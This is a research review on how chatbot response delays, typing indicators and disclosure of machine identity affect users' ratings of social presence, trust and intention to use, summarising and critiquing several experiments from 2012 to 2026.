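# Telling users they are talking to a machine, and how it changes their response to human-like chatbot cues

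## Human-like cues, disclosure, and what users believe

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in writing or speech. Shops, banks and phone companies use chatbots to answer customers, and designers often give them human-like features, such as a name, a face or a short delay before each reply. Researchers have studied people's responses to such features since the 1990s. These responses may depend on whether people know they are talking to a program.

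Suppose a customer asks an online clothes shop whether a jacket comes in a larger size and gets the answer "Yes, up to XXL" three seconds later. If a shop assistant wrote it, the customer can suppose that the assistant read the question, checked the stock and typed, all rather quickly. A chatbot can produce that sentence in a fraction of a second, so its delay needs another explanation. Perhaps it was searching a database, the connection was slow, or a designer added the wait to make the chatbot seem more like a person. The customer may also conclude that a person has taken over the chat, or may not think about the pause at all.

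### Timing, typing and other cues

A human-like cue is a chatbot feature that resembles human conduct or appearance, such as a name, a portrait, small talk, a joke, a hesitation ("um") or a typing error that the program then corrects. The cues that matter most here concern timing. Response delay, which Lew and Walther (2023) call response latency in *Social Scripts and Expectancy Violations*, is the time between a user's message and the reply. A static delay is the same for every message, while a dynamic delay varies with the message. For example, a program that waits 50 milliseconds for each character of its reply takes half a second to send ten characters and three seconds to send sixty.

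A typing indicator is an on-screen sign, such as moving dots, that the partner is writing. In *A Cracked Mirror* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026), a study of how people perceive gender in chatbot conversation, the indicator ran while a language model generated its reply. A designer can also show the dots during an artificial delay, after the reply is finished, and the user sees no difference. Unlike a chatbot's name or face, which somebody chose, a pause may be unintentional, caused by a slow server.

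*Texting with Human-like Conversational Agents* found in an online experiment that nonverbal cues on their own made a chatbot seem less human-like, so the effects of such cues do not simply add up.

### Told identity and believed identity

Disclosure means telling users that their conversation partner is a machine. An operator or experimenter can instead call the partner human or say nothing about its identity. Told identity is what the user is told the partner is, and believed identity is what the user thinks it is. The two can differ under each kind of announcement.

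Fadaei and colleagues told all 1,060 participants that they would chat with AI agents, and the chat window showed the label "AI agent". They also instructed the language models to write in an informal, human-like way. After five short chats, they asked participants how the study had described their partner, with "I do not remember" as one of the answers. They then asked whether participants themselves thought the partner was an AI agent, a human participant, or impossible to tell. A wrong answer to the first question suggests that the participant missed or forgot the notice. Someone who answers it correctly and then picks "a human participant" has understood the notice but doubts it.

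Telling participants that they are talking to a human often requires deception. In *Does Humanity Matter?*, Appel, von der Pütten and colleagues (2012) told half of their 90 participants that another participant in the next room would ask them questions, and the other half that an artificial intelligence program would. In both cases the experimenter next door triggered the same five fixed sentences, acting as a hidden operator, a person who secretly produces the messages attributed to a machine. This keeps the messages constant while the label changes, but it does not guarantee that participants believe the label. Those told they had a human partner had some reason to suspect a program if they noticed that the questions never responded to their previous answers.

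Users who aren't told whether they are chatting with a person or a machine will guess. Researchers sometimes withhold this information on purpose. In *Beyond Words* (2025), participants spent time in a waiting room, which made a human partner more plausible, and then chatted with partners identified only as Blue, Green and Red. In such a design, a pause can change what users guess, so it is hard to tell whether the pause affected their ratings directly or by changing the guess.

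Experimenters control only what they tell people, while most theories in this field concern what people believe. Suppose experimenters tell one group that it is talking to a human and another that it is talking to a machine, and a fifth of each group believes the opposite. If these doubters respond according to their belief, the measured difference between the groups shrinks to 60% of the true effect of belief. A small effect of the label can therefore mean either that identity matters little or that many participants did not believe the label.

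### Ratings of humanness and social presence

Most studies measure users' responses with a questionnaire after the chat. Participants rate their agreement with a set of statements, often from 1 to 7, and the researchers average the ratings. Two of these measures appear throughout the literature.

Perceived humanness is how human-like users rate the partner, which differs from whether they believe the partner is human. A customer may find a chatbot very human-like and never doubt that it is a program. *Anthropomorphism of computers* (2012) varied whether a health website had a human-like character and how interactive the site was, and found signs that users judged it in human terms even without deliberately crediting it with humanness. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), people worked in groups of three, rated each teammate's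 humanness and separately marked each one as human, AI or "not sure". They could not tell human from AI teammates better than chance, yet they gave the AI teammates slightly lower humanness ratings on average, 5.10 against 5.40 for humans.

Social presence is the rated feeling of being in contact with someone, and ratings depend heavily on how the scale is worded. Appel and colleagues asked participants to judge, for example, whether they were "in the presence of another person in the room with me". Participants who have just been told that their partner is a computer have an obvious reason to rate that statement low, even if the conversation felt lively. Appel and colleagues noticed this problem in their own study and recommended items that refer to an "interaction partner" instead. Other scales cover warmth, sociability and a sense of human contact, which users can attribute to a chatbot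 they know is a machine without contradicting themselves.

### What the theories predict for a delayed reply

Social response theory, also called "computers are social actors" or "ethopoeia", comes from the communication researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviewed experiments in which people applied social rules to computers "mindlessly", meaning automatically and without reflecting on whether the rules made sense. In one, described in *It doesn't matter what you are!* (von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues, 2010), people rated a computer's performance more kindly when that computer asked for the rating than when another one did, as they might to spare a colleague's feelings. Nass's explanation is that human brains evolved when only humans showed social behaviour, so language, turn-taking or a familiar social role is enough to trigger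 the usual response. Von der Pütten and colleagues also describe a revised version of the theory, in which more cues produce a stronger response.

On this theory, a delayed reply should have the same effect whether users know they are talking to a machine or believe they are talking to a human. People need time to read and type, so a delay is a human-like cue and should raise social presence in both cases. It is less clear whether a delay should also make the partner more likeable, because the norms for how quickly people should reply are mixed. Lew and Walther point out that customers tend to prefer quick answers, while a slow email can be a sign that two people are at ease with each other. They left open whether a delay would raise or lower credibility and attractiveness.

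The communication researcher Judee Burgoon developed expectancy violations theory from the late 1970s to explain how people respond when a partner in a human encounter doesn't behave as they expected. Unexpected behaviour draws attention and makes the judgement that follows more extreme. People therefore judge a pleasant surprise more favourably than equally pleasant behaviour they expected, and an unpleasant surprise more harshly than an expected disappointment. Burgoon, Bonito and colleagues (2016) extended the theory to animated computer characters, reasoning that users have expectations of them much as they do of people.

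How users react to a pause should depend on what they expect. Lew and Walther assumed that people expect fast replies from chatbots but not from humans, and tested these assumptions in a pilot survey of 97 people. If the assumptions hold, a three-second wait is an unpleasant surprise from a known machine but normal from a supposed human, so the delay should count against the machine in particular. The prediction may fail for people who have never used a chatbot, because they may expect it to reply at the pace of a friend and find an instant answer stranger than a delayed one.

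Appel and colleagues call the view that a human partner will always have more social influence than an artificial one the "agency assumption". They trace it to the social psychologist Jim Blascovich, but his threshold model is more conditional than that. Blascovich and Beall (2010), in *Digital Immersive Virtual Environments and Instructional Computing*, describe the model for figures in virtual reality. They call a figure an avatar if the user believes it represents a person, and an agent if the user believes it is only a program. Social influence begins once the user feels engaged with another being. The belief that a mind is present and the realism of the figure's communication both contribute to that feeling. A figure believed to be human needs very little realism to cross the threshold, while a known machine needs nearly perfect realism, at least when the situation matters to the user.

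So a supposed human should have more influence than a known machine whether or not the reply is late. The delay should matter little for the supposed human, who is already over the threshold. For the known machine, it adds a little realism, which will have no effect unless the rest of the conversation is already very convincing. This reading stretches the model somewhat, because Blascovich and Beall derive realism from movement, body shape and photographic likeness, which a text window lacks.

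They also make an exception for reflexes, which do not depend on belief. A user flinches at a virtual punch about equally whether a person or a program threw it. In the dispute with Nass, much therefore depends on how people process a pause. If they react to it as they do to the punch, social response theory should hold for timing, and disclosure should change little. If they stop to wonder why the reply took so long, their answer will depend on who they think was writing.

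Appel and colleagues describe a humour experiment by Nass's own group in which people responded socially to a joking computer, but more strongly when they thought the jokes came from a person. The group concluded that conversing with a computer is not identical to conversing with a human through a computer, and that being social is a matter of degree.

### Testing a cue and a label together

To test whether a delayed reply affects people differently when they are told their partner is a human or a machine, researchers usually vary both the delay and the description of the partner. Half of the participants get instant replies and half get delayed ones, and within each half some are told that the partner is human and others that it is a machine. This is a between-subjects design, because each person is in only one of the four groups. It suits the question because participants who chatted with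 both a "human" and a "chatbot" would probably guess what the study is about. Its drawback is that people differ in how generously they rate anything, and random assignment evens out these differences only if the groups are large enough.

A main effect is one factor's average effect across the levels of the other, such as the delay's effect averaged over both labels or the label's effect averaged over both speeds. An interaction occurs when one factor's effect depends on the level of the other. In an invented example, a delay raises social presence from 4 to 5 when the partner is labeled human and from 3 to 4 when it is labeled a machine. The delay adds one point under both labels, so there is no interaction. If it instead lowers the machine's score from 3 to 2, its effect is plus one for the human label and minus one for the machine label, an interaction of two points. The delay's average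 effect is then zero, and a researcher who looked only at that average would wrongly conclude that the delay does nothing.

Social response theory implies no interaction between cue and label. Whether expectancy violations theory implies one depends on how users value the pause. Suppose a quick reply scores +1 and a slow one −1, and the score doubles when the behaviour is a surprise. If users expect people to be slow and machines to be quick, a quick human gets +2 and a slow human −1, while a quick machine gets +1 and a slow machine −2. The delay lowers the score by three points with either partner, and the surprises give the human a general advantage, which the agency assumption also predicts. An interaction appears if users interpret the pause differently depending on the partner, for example as care from a person and as a fault in a program.

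Interactions are also harder to detect than main effects. With four equal groups, the uncertainty around the interaction is twice that around the cue's average effect. A study like that of Appel and colleagues, with 90 people in four groups, would reliably detect only an interaction larger than the ordinary spread in people's ratings. By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than one time in twenty. Finding "no significant interaction" in a study with 90 people is therefore weak evidence that the cue has the same effect with both partners.

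*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) is the largest body of evidence on human and machine partners. This meta-analysis pools the results of 146 studies from 2003 to 2024 in which a machine and a human performed equally well. People rated the machines as slightly less socially present, and as less likeable and less competent. Trust and willingness to disclose personal information did not differ significantly, although the evidence for equal trust was ambiguous where researchers had measured it by questionnaire. The gap in likeability was clear when the two partners looked different and not significant when they looked the same, so part of the apparent effect of identity may come from appearance. Too few studies had measured social presence for a similar analysis of that gap. A difference between partners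 also doesn't show whether a pause has the same effect for both. Only studies that vary the pause and the label together can show that.

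## Delayed replies from an announced chatbot: the Karlsruhe experiments

Some companies slow their chatbots down on purpose. The airline Lufthansa added delays to its chatbot Mildred after customers complained that it replied unnaturally fast, according to Seitz's doctoral thesis, *Social Actor or Technology?* (2024). Ulrich Gnewuch, Stefan Morana and their colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology tested whether such delays help.

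Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2018), in *Faster is Not Always Better*, ran an online experiment with 79 people in a customer service setting. One version of the chatbot replied almost at once, while the other used a dynamic delay that was longer when the user's message and the reply were harder to read. People who got the delayed replies found the chatbot more human-like, reported more social presence and were more satisfied with the conversation. The researchers saw this as support for social response theory, since users seemed to judge the chatbot's timing as they would a person's.

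The gain in satisfaction is surprising because customers usually want quick answers. But with about 40 people per group, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of roughly two thirds of a standard deviation or more. Studies this small also tend to overestimate the size of any significant effect they find.

The group also tested typing indicators in an online experiment. *The Chatbot is typing* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2018) reports the preliminary finding that a graphical indicator raised social presence, but only among people who had never used a chatbot. *Designing the Human-Chatbot Interaction* (Morana, 2019), a set of workshop slides, gives more of the design. The test statistics imply 189 participants, who saw either no indicator, three dots, or a text notice that the chatbot was typing. Asked from 1 to 7 whether the chatbot had shown that it was preparing a message,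 people gave the dots 6.78 and the text notice 6.89, against 2.59 with no indicator. The two indicators were therefore about equally noticeable, so the advantage of the dots must have some other cause, perhaps that people associate them with chatting to friends.

### The 2022 laboratory study

The Karlsruhe researchers had found that delayed replies made users more satisfied, while another group had found that a delayed chatbot was less likeable. In their next study, *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human-Chatbot Interaction*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2022) suspected that the results differed because of what users were used to.

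The experimenters invited students to a laboratory and analysed the data of 202 of them, aged 18 to 41. Each student got an invented mobile phone bill showing, for instance, far more data use than the plan included, and had to find a better plan by chatting with an advisory chatbot. The experimenters told everyone beforehand that they would be talking to a chatbot and not a human. Participants typed their own messages, and the conversations lasted about five minutes.

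The chatbot replied to 67 participants within 200 to 400 milliseconds, the time the network needed. For the other 135, it waited 2.3 seconds on average. Of those 135 participants, 63 had a static delay of exactly 2.3 seconds, and 72 had a dynamic delay. The dialogue was the same for everyone.

To set the dynamic delay, the program scored each message with the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, a formula for how hard a text is to read:

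C = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Long sentences and long words raise the score, while "Hello" scores −3.40. A score of zero or less added no delay. Above zero, the delay grew with the logarithm of the score, so it rose quickly at first and then more slowly. The program calculated the time a person would need to read the user's message and the time they would need to write the reply, and the user waited for the sum of the two.

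In one exchange from the study's online appendix, the user writes "I paid about 32 €", which scores −1.94 and adds no delay. The chatbot says "Got it" and asks how many minutes of national calls the user made last month. Its reply has 15 words, 19 syllables and two sentences, so C = 0.39 × 7.5 + 11.8 × 1.267 − 15.59 = 2.28, and the user waits 1.892 seconds. In a longer exchange, the user's request for help adds 1.214 seconds and the chatbot's reply adds 2.353, for a total of 3.567 seconds.

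The appendix gives the delay in seconds as 0.5 × ln(C + 0.5) + 1.5, where ln is the natural logarithm. That would make the wait in the first exchange 2.011 seconds. All the delays in the worked examples fit 0.75 × (ln(C + 0.5) + 1.5) instead, so the formula probably contains a misprint.

After the chat, participants rated five statements about social presence from 1 to 7, such as "I felt a sense of human warmth in the chatbot". They also said how often they used chatbots. The 92 who answered "never" count as novices and the other 110 as experienced users.

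| Average social presence (1–7) | Instant replies | Delayed replies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 3.12 | 3.80 | +0.68 |
| Experienced users | 4.25 | 3.74 | −0.51 |
| Everyone | 3.71 | 3.76 | +0.05 |

Across the whole sample, the delay made almost no difference to social presence. Among novices, it raised social presence by 0.69 points after adjustment for age, gender and sociability (95% CI 0.14 to 1.23). Among experienced users, it lowered social presence by 0.51 points (95% CI −1.02 to −0.01). The interaction between delay and experience was −1.20 points and clearly significant. Gnewuch and colleagues had predicted that delay would have a positive effect in general, and they count this prediction as supported. However, as they note, the coefficient they cite is the effect for novices only.

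### Why the effect reversed

Experienced users rated the instant chatbot 1.13 points higher than novices did, but the two groups rated the delayed chatbot almost the same. The 0.06-point difference for the delayed chatbot could easily be due to chance.

Gnewuch and colleagues explain this by combining social response theory with expectancy violations theory. Novices carry over their expectations from chats with people, who cannot reply in a third of a second. An instant reply surprises them and makes them think about what they are talking to, which interrupts social responses that are supposed to be automatic. Experienced users expect an instant reply, so a delay has this effect on them instead.

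The ratings fit this explanation only if experienced users also feel more social presence with chatbots in general. Otherwise they should have rated the delayed chatbot lower than novices did, because it disappointed them and suited the novices. The ratings would make sense if experienced users generally rated chatbots about half a point higher. This is plausible, since people who find chatbots cold have little reason to go back to them, but the experiment cannot separate this general difference from the effect of expectations.

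The researchers did not measure how fast participants expected a chatbot to reply, because they feared that asking beforehand would make participants pay attention to the timing. They also didn't ask participants how they explained the pause.

The experimenters randomly assigned the delay, but not participants' previous experience with chatbots. Students who had never used one by then may have been less interested in technology or more sceptical of it, and either trait could affect how they respond to an instant reply. The researchers ruled out one such explanation, that slow typists are more struck by an instant reply than fast ones. They calculated each participant's typing speed from the chat logs and found that including it in the analysis left the results unchanged. Typing speed also did not alter the effect of delay the way experience did.

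Most of the "experienced" users also had little experience. Of the 110, 62 used chatbots once or twice a year, and only 29 used them at least weekly. It is a little surprising that such limited use would create firm expectations about speed. The comparison is also small, since the averages imply that only 32 novices and 35 experienced users got instant replies.

The negative effect among experienced users is the less secure of the two findings, since its confidence interval almost reaches zero. Morana also presented results from what seems to be an earlier stage of the same laboratory work, in which four groups received near-instant replies, a dynamic delay, a medium static delay or a long one. Novices reported the most social presence with the medium delay, closely followed by the dynamic and long ones. Experienced users did not differ significantly between the four timings. Splitting people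 into four groups makes a modest effect harder to detect, so the two analyses can both be right, but only the gain among novices appeared in both.

Participants in the published study rated the chatbot's speed from 1 (slow) to 7 (fast). The instant version got 6.67 and the delayed version 5.81, so the study compares a very fast chatbot with a fairly fast one. Gnewuch and colleagues suspect that social presence first rises and then falls as delays get longer, but all the delays in their study were short.

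Static and dynamic delays did not differ significantly in their effect on social presence, perceived speed or intention to use. With groups of 72 and 63 participants, the experiment could have missed a difference of up to about half a standard deviation. If the result holds, a fixed wait before every message, even "Hello", works as well as one that depends on the text, which counts against the idea that users respond to a convincing imitation of reading and typing.

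### From social presence to intention to use

Companies care more about whether customers would use the chatbot again than about whether they sensed human warmth. Gnewuch and colleagues therefore used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the delay's effect on intention to use passed through social presence. This method multiplies the delay's effect on social presence by how much intention to use rises with each additional point of social presence.

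For novices, each point of social presence was associated with 0.66 points more intention to use the chatbot, so the delay's indirect effect was 0.69 × 0.66, or about 0.45 points. For experienced users, the figure was only 0.30, and the indirect effect was −0.51 × 0.30, or about −0.15, with an interval of −0.37 to −0.002 that only just excludes zero. Experienced users seem to care less whether a chatbot feels sociable. At social presence ratings below 2.74, novices were significantly less willing to use the chatbot than experienced users who gave it the same rating.

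The plain averages for intention to use differed little compared with the ordinary spread of about 1.6 points. Novices averaged 4.20 with instant replies and 4.34 with delayed ones, while experienced users averaged 4.66 and 4.58. The experimenters also controlled the delay but not the feeling of social presence, so the link between social presence and intention to use may be overstated. Someone who liked the chatbot for any reason would probably rate both highly, and the analysis would count that as an effect of social presence. The study therefore gives good evidence that a delay changes how a chatbot feels to people who know it is a machine, but weak evidence that it changes whether they want to use it.

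### When the delay backfired

Lennart Seitz and Sigrid Bekmeier-Feuerhahn of Leuphana University Lüneburg started from a different idea, that customers want fast service from a chatbot. Their 2023 paper, *'Please, Just Make Service Faster'*, reports three online experiments that used videos of chats as well as working chatbots. Delays lowered people's intention to use the chatbot, and lower ratings of its usefulness accounted for the whole drop. The drop was smaller among people who ascribed human traits to the chatbot.

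Seitz describes a longer series of five experiments by the same pair. Four of them compared a plain chatbot, a quick-replying chatbot with human-like cues such as a name and portrait, and the same human-like chatbot with dynamic delays. In the hotel-booking chats, the delays lasted 4 to 18 seconds. In the chats about train tickets and medical complaints, the chatbot waited 133 milliseconds per character of its reply, the pace of a very fast typist, or eight seconds for 60 characters. The table shows the average intention to use the chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 7, for the experiments that measured it with all three chatbots.

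| Task | Participants | Plain chatbot | Human-like, quick | Human-like, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel booking, watched on video | 399 | 4.60 | 4.49 | 4.07 |
| Hotel booking, own chat | 315 | 4.82 | 4.42 | 3.43 |
| Train tickets, own chat | 208 | 4.55 | 4.60 | 3.13 |
| Medical assessment, own chat | 209 | 4.61 | 4.58 | 4.27 |

The losses were larger when people sat through the delays themselves than when they watched a video. The delayed chatbot lost almost a point and a half with train tickets, but the differences in the medical chat were not significant. Seitz's explanation is that a medical question makes people think of a human adviser and therefore expect human timing. Patients may also be more willing to wait for an important answer. Participants felt that the delayed medical chat took less time than the delayed ticket chat, although the messages were of similar length.

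In the fifth experiment, 303 people booked a hotel and then rated the company behind the website. The company got 5.70 points with the quick human-like chatbot and 4.54 with the delayed one. Participants were about equally satisfied with the hotels the chatbots recommended, so the wait alone seems to have damaged the company's reputation.

The delays also did not make the chatbot seem more human. In a preliminary test with 129 people, the quick human-like chatbot scored 4.70 for human-likeness and the delayed one 4.59. The ticket and medical chats gave similar results. This contradicts the 2018 Karlsruhe experiment, in which a delay raised perceived humanness. Seitz suggests that users have since learned that chatbots can reply immediately, and that very short and very long delays may both be unwelcome. The Lüneburg delays were several times longer than the Karlsruhe ones, so the data cannot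 show which explanation is right.

One of the five experiments varied the label as well as the delay. Participants watched a video of a hotel-booking chat in which the agent replied either quickly or slowly. The experimenters described the quick agent as a chatbot, and the slow one as a chatbot to some participants and a human to others. Both slow groups saw the same video. Afterwards the experimenters asked who the agent had been, and excluded the 64 of 434 attentive participants who answered wrongly. Among the remaining 370, intention to use was 5.05 for the quick chatbot, 4.58 for the slow human and 4.09 for the slow chatbot.

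The same slow conversation thus scored half a point higher when people took the agent for a human. The experimenters also measured disappointment by subtracting each participant's rating of the agent's usefulness after the video from the usefulness they had expected beforehand. The slow chatbot fell short of expectations by 0.81 points more than the quick chatbot did. For the slow human, the difference was 0.35 points and not significant.

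Seitz concludes that delays violate expectations only when people believe they are watching a chatbot. The design cannot quite establish this, because it did not include a human agent who replied quickly. Such an agent might have scored 5.05 as well, or 4.58, so we can't calculate how much the delay affected the human's score. Participants' ratings from before the video also fit awkwardly with this conclusion, since they did not expect the chatbot to be any more useful than the human. They may have expected it to be faster but less competent, which a single rating of usefulness would not show.

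Participants' behaviour in the live hotel chats gave a further hint. The experimenters looked for signs that people were treating the chatbot as a person, such as greeting it, thanking it or using its name, and found them in the messages of 65 people but not in those of the other 242. Only the 242 clearly found the chatbot less useful and, as a result, intended to use it less. The estimate for the 65 was close to zero but very uncertain, because the group was small and spread over three chatbots.

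### A world with few novices

Almost half of the Karlsruhe students had never used a chatbot. Seitz notes that chatbot use surged after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and a laboratory today would struggle to recruit such a group of students. Any conclusion about current users is therefore an inference, and it depends on why experience mattered.

With the 2022 estimates, the average effect of a delay on social presence is 0.69 times the share of novices minus 0.51 times the share of experienced users. It is zero when about 43% of users are novices, close to the 46% in the study, which explains why the overall averages hardly differed. If experience itself turns people against delays, the average effect would be −0.39 points with 10% novices, and an artificial pause that had no overall effect on the Karlsruhe students would now make an announced chatbot seem less sociable to most of its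 users.

But expectancy violations theory is about what people expect, and people who use chatbots more don't always expect faster replies. Gnewuch and colleagues assumed that their experienced users knew chatbots that answered at once. Many people now think of chatbots as programs like ChatGPT, which write out their answers while the user reads along. Longer waits have become familiar too, and people may take them as a sign of deliberation, as in the 2026 experiment in NYU's *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better*. Such users may find a two-second pause normal, so the effect the Karlsruhe group found among experienced users could shrink or vanish. It might persist with a shop's chatbot, from which customers want only a delivery date.

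The comparison between novices and experienced users has also become harder to repeat. People who have still never used a chatbot are probably older than the Karlsruhe students or avoid such programs on principle, so they would differ from other people in much more than their expectations about speed. A new study would do better to measure those expectations directly. Asking a separate sample, as Lew and Walther did in their pilot survey, would avoid alerting participants in the main experiment.

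## Slow answers and typing signs from AI systems, 2024 to 2026

The Karlsruhe chatbot delayed its replies by two or three seconds. Later experiments tried delays of up to a minute and added typing dots, explanations and expressions of sympathy. Nearly all of them told participants from the start that they were talking to a machine, unlike *Beyond Words*, in which chatbots corrected their own typing and participants didn't know what they were talking to.

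### Two, nine or twenty seconds

In an experiment led by Felicia Fang-Yi Tan and Oded Nov of New York University, 240 American adults completed three short writing tasks with help from GPT-4o, then the default model in the free version of ChatGPT (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026, *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*). The instructions called it an AI assistant, and all participants already used such assistants at least once a month. About half did creative tasks, such as writing a slogan for a school platform. The others asked for advice, for instance on how to answer a friend who wants to leave a marketing job to become an artist.

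Each participant waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for every answer to start, whatever the question. The program requested the text from GPT-4o immediately but held it until the delay ended, then displayed it at a fixed 25 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. Participants saw a pulsing cursor while they waited. The researchers left out any "thinking" label because they wanted to know how people would interpret the wait itself.

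Afterwards, participants rated the answers on seven qualities from 1 to 7. The average rating for thoughtfulness was 5.76 after a 2-second wait, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. For usefulness, it was 6.19 after 2 seconds and 6.44 after 9, and the 20-second group did not differ significantly from either. These gaps are about a third of the ordinary spread in ratings, and the length of the wait explains roughly 4% of the variation in thoughtfulness ratings.

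The wait had no significant effect on the other five ratings, which covered clarity, relevance, grasp of the task, trustworthiness and whether the answers met expectations. It also did not change how demanding people found the work, how often they copied text or how many messages they sent. The number of messages depended more on the type of task, averaging 6.2 for creative tasks and 5.1 for advice.

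The researchers tested seven ratings, so they had seven chances to find an effect by luck. The Bonferroni method, a strict correction for this, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by seven, giving about 0.007. The result for thoughtfulness is right at that threshold (p = 0.007), and the result for usefulness (p = 0.028) does not meet it.

The researchers also excluded 63 people whose typical wait was more than 20% longer than intended. The limit was 0.4 extra seconds in the 2-second group and 4 in the 20-second group, so a slow internet connection could disqualify someone from the first group much more easily. The groups may therefore have differed slightly in ways other than waiting time.

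Press coverage made the result sound stronger. WSN (2026), NYU's student newspaper, reported that people consistently judged the slow answers more useful and more intelligent, even though every group received the same output. The seven ratings did not include intelligence, and the answers differed because participants wrote their own questions and GPT-4o generated a new answer each time. However, the same model answered every group, so the answers should have been equally good on average.

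### Deliberation rather than a person

Tan and colleagues explain the higher ratings partly by the effort heuristic, people's habit of judging a thing's quality by how much work seems to have gone into it. On this reading, users who know they are talking to an AI take a long pause as a sign that it is working hard on the answer, without needing to suspect that a person is typing.

Participants' comments give this some support. The experimenters asked everyone whether they had noticed a delay, and 140 people said yes (27% of the 2-second group, 66% of the 9-second group and 82% of the 20-second group). Of these, 43 wrote that the AI had been thinking or processing, and another 63 said the delay made little or no difference to them. About 14% suspected a technical problem, and 7% described the wait as frustrating or disruptive. The coders sorted the comments into seven themes, none of which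 was a suspicion that a human was answering.

But the 43 are fewer than a fifth of all participants, and the question may have encouraged their answers, because it asked how the delays had affected their judgement of the responses and named thoughtfulness as one of the qualities they might discuss. The analysis also doesn't show whether the people who inferred deliberation gave higher ratings than the others.

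Tan and colleagues regard some of these comments about "thinking" as anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to things. But people may use the word loosely, as they do when a computer is slow to open a file. The experiment did not measure social presence or perceived humanness, so it cannot show whether the longer waits also made the AI seem more like a person.

### Explaining the wait

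*Explaining the Wait* (Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass, 2024) reports an experiment at Delft University of Technology that found no sign that a delay increased social presence. The analysis covered ratings from 194 people who watched a video of someone asking a chatbot about astronomy and knew that they were judging a chatbot.

One version answered in about 0.3 seconds, while the other used a variant of the Karlsruhe formula and waited 3.9 seconds before giving a four-sentence answer about supernovae. The researchers had first tried a delay of 50 milliseconds per character, but eight of the ten students in a preliminary test found it too slow.

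In half of the videos, the chatbot also explained how it was producing its answer. The quick version said it was searching its knowledge base for the best match, and the slow version said it was generating the answer with its latest AI model. Participants then rated their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 7.

| Average trust (1–7) | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Instant answers | 5.58 | 6.04 |
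| Delayed answers | 5.91 | 5.81 |

The explanation raised trust in the instant chatbot by almost half a point but did not significantly change trust in the delayed one. The interaction between delay and explanation was just significant (p = 0.044). Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who know ChatGPT are used to waiting for answers, so an instant answer needs explaining. The Karlsruhe researchers had assumed the opposite about experienced users.

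Without an explanation, people trusted the delayed chatbot 0.33 points more than the instant one. Zhang and colleagues report this as significant, but their p-value of 0.044 comes from a one-sided test, which considers only differences in one direction. The usual two-sided test gives about 0.09. Social presence, the sense of being with someone, was low for both chatbots, at 2.75 for the instant one and 2.67 for the delayed one, so any increase in trust from the delay probably didn't come from greater social presence.

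At least in the delayed version, the explanation was false. Zhang and colleagues had prepared all the answers in advance with ChatGPT, so the slow chatbot was not generating anything when it claimed to be. They acknowledge this and call the statements "justifications" because they need not describe the real mechanism. People who saw the statements still rated the chatbot as more transparent, at 3.84 against 3.30.

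### Typing dots during a long wait

A typing indicator gives users less information than a written explanation, but it can make a long wait more tolerable. Kim, Shams and Kim (2025), in *From Seconds to Sentiments*, showed 214 students a video of a hotel booking with a chatbot and asked them to imagine being the customer. The chatbot answered instantly, after 5 seconds or after 20 seconds, and the video showed either moving dots or nothing during the wait.

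Without typing dots, satisfaction on a 7-point scale was 5.67 for instant replies, 5.62 after 5 seconds and 4.40 after 20. Adding the dots raised the 20-second chatbot's score to 5.45, which removed most of the drop, but made no significant difference to the two faster chatbots.

Kim and colleagues think that the dots made the chatbot feel more like a human partner, and that customers are willing to wait for a human partner. They estimate that social presence accounted for 0.47 points of the dots' benefit, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.95. But customers can also see from moving dots that the system hasn't crashed. Separating the two explanations would have required testing a sign with no human associations, such as a progress bar.

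The dots may also explain why a 20-second delay did so much harm here and so little in the NYU experiment, where a pulsing cursor showed all participants that something was happening. The tasks also differed. A user who has asked for help with a delicate email can believe that a better answer takes longer, but a customer who has asked about parking has little reason to. The Lüneburg experiments, in which delays made a hotel-booking chatbot less attractive, fit this pattern.

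### A pause before a sympathetic reply

In Kim and colleagues' second experiment, 164 participants watched an angry customer complain to a chatbot about a hotel that had almost doubled the price of a room by adding cleaning charges. In one version, the chatbot only apologised briefly and cancelled the booking. In the other, it also expressed sympathy, with lines such as "I totally understand how you feel about what happened." Participants then rated a single statement, that they would use a chatbot like this to book accommodation in future.

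| Intention to use the chatbot (1–7) | Instant | 5 seconds | 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replies | 4.43 | 4.15 | 3.25 |
| Sympathetic replies | 4.44 | 5.80 | 5.13 |

Sympathy made no difference when it arrived instantly. After a 5-second pause, the sympathetic chatbot scored more than a point higher than when it replied instantly. Its score after a 20-second pause did not differ significantly from either. Kim and colleagues conclude that instant sympathy seems insincere and that a short wait makes it more believable. However, they asked participants only about warmth and harmony in their relationship with the chatbot, not about sincerity. The estimates are also rough, because each of the six groups had only about 27 people.

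*The Role of Robotic Response Speed in De-anthropomorphisation of AI Chatbots* (Manoj, Poonia and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot from Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh that also paused before some answers. Its design, however, was meant to stop users from overestimating the intelligence and emotional understanding of chatbots. It answered factual questions quickly to emphasise that it was a computer. When a user raised an emotional matter or asked for an opinion, it waited and added a disclaimer that it was artificial. The comparison chatbot answered every kind of question at the same pace.

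The disclaimers told users during the chat that they were dealing with a machine. In a survey, the delayed emotional replies with disclaimers led people to attribute fewer human qualities to the chatbot. Manoj and colleagues credit timing and transparency together, but because the design combined them, the disclaimer alone may have caused the effect. Kim and colleagues' results make this more likely, since their participants felt closer to a chatbot that paused before emotional replies without any disclaimer. An experiment that varied the pause and the disclaimer separately could settle the question.

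### Younger and older users

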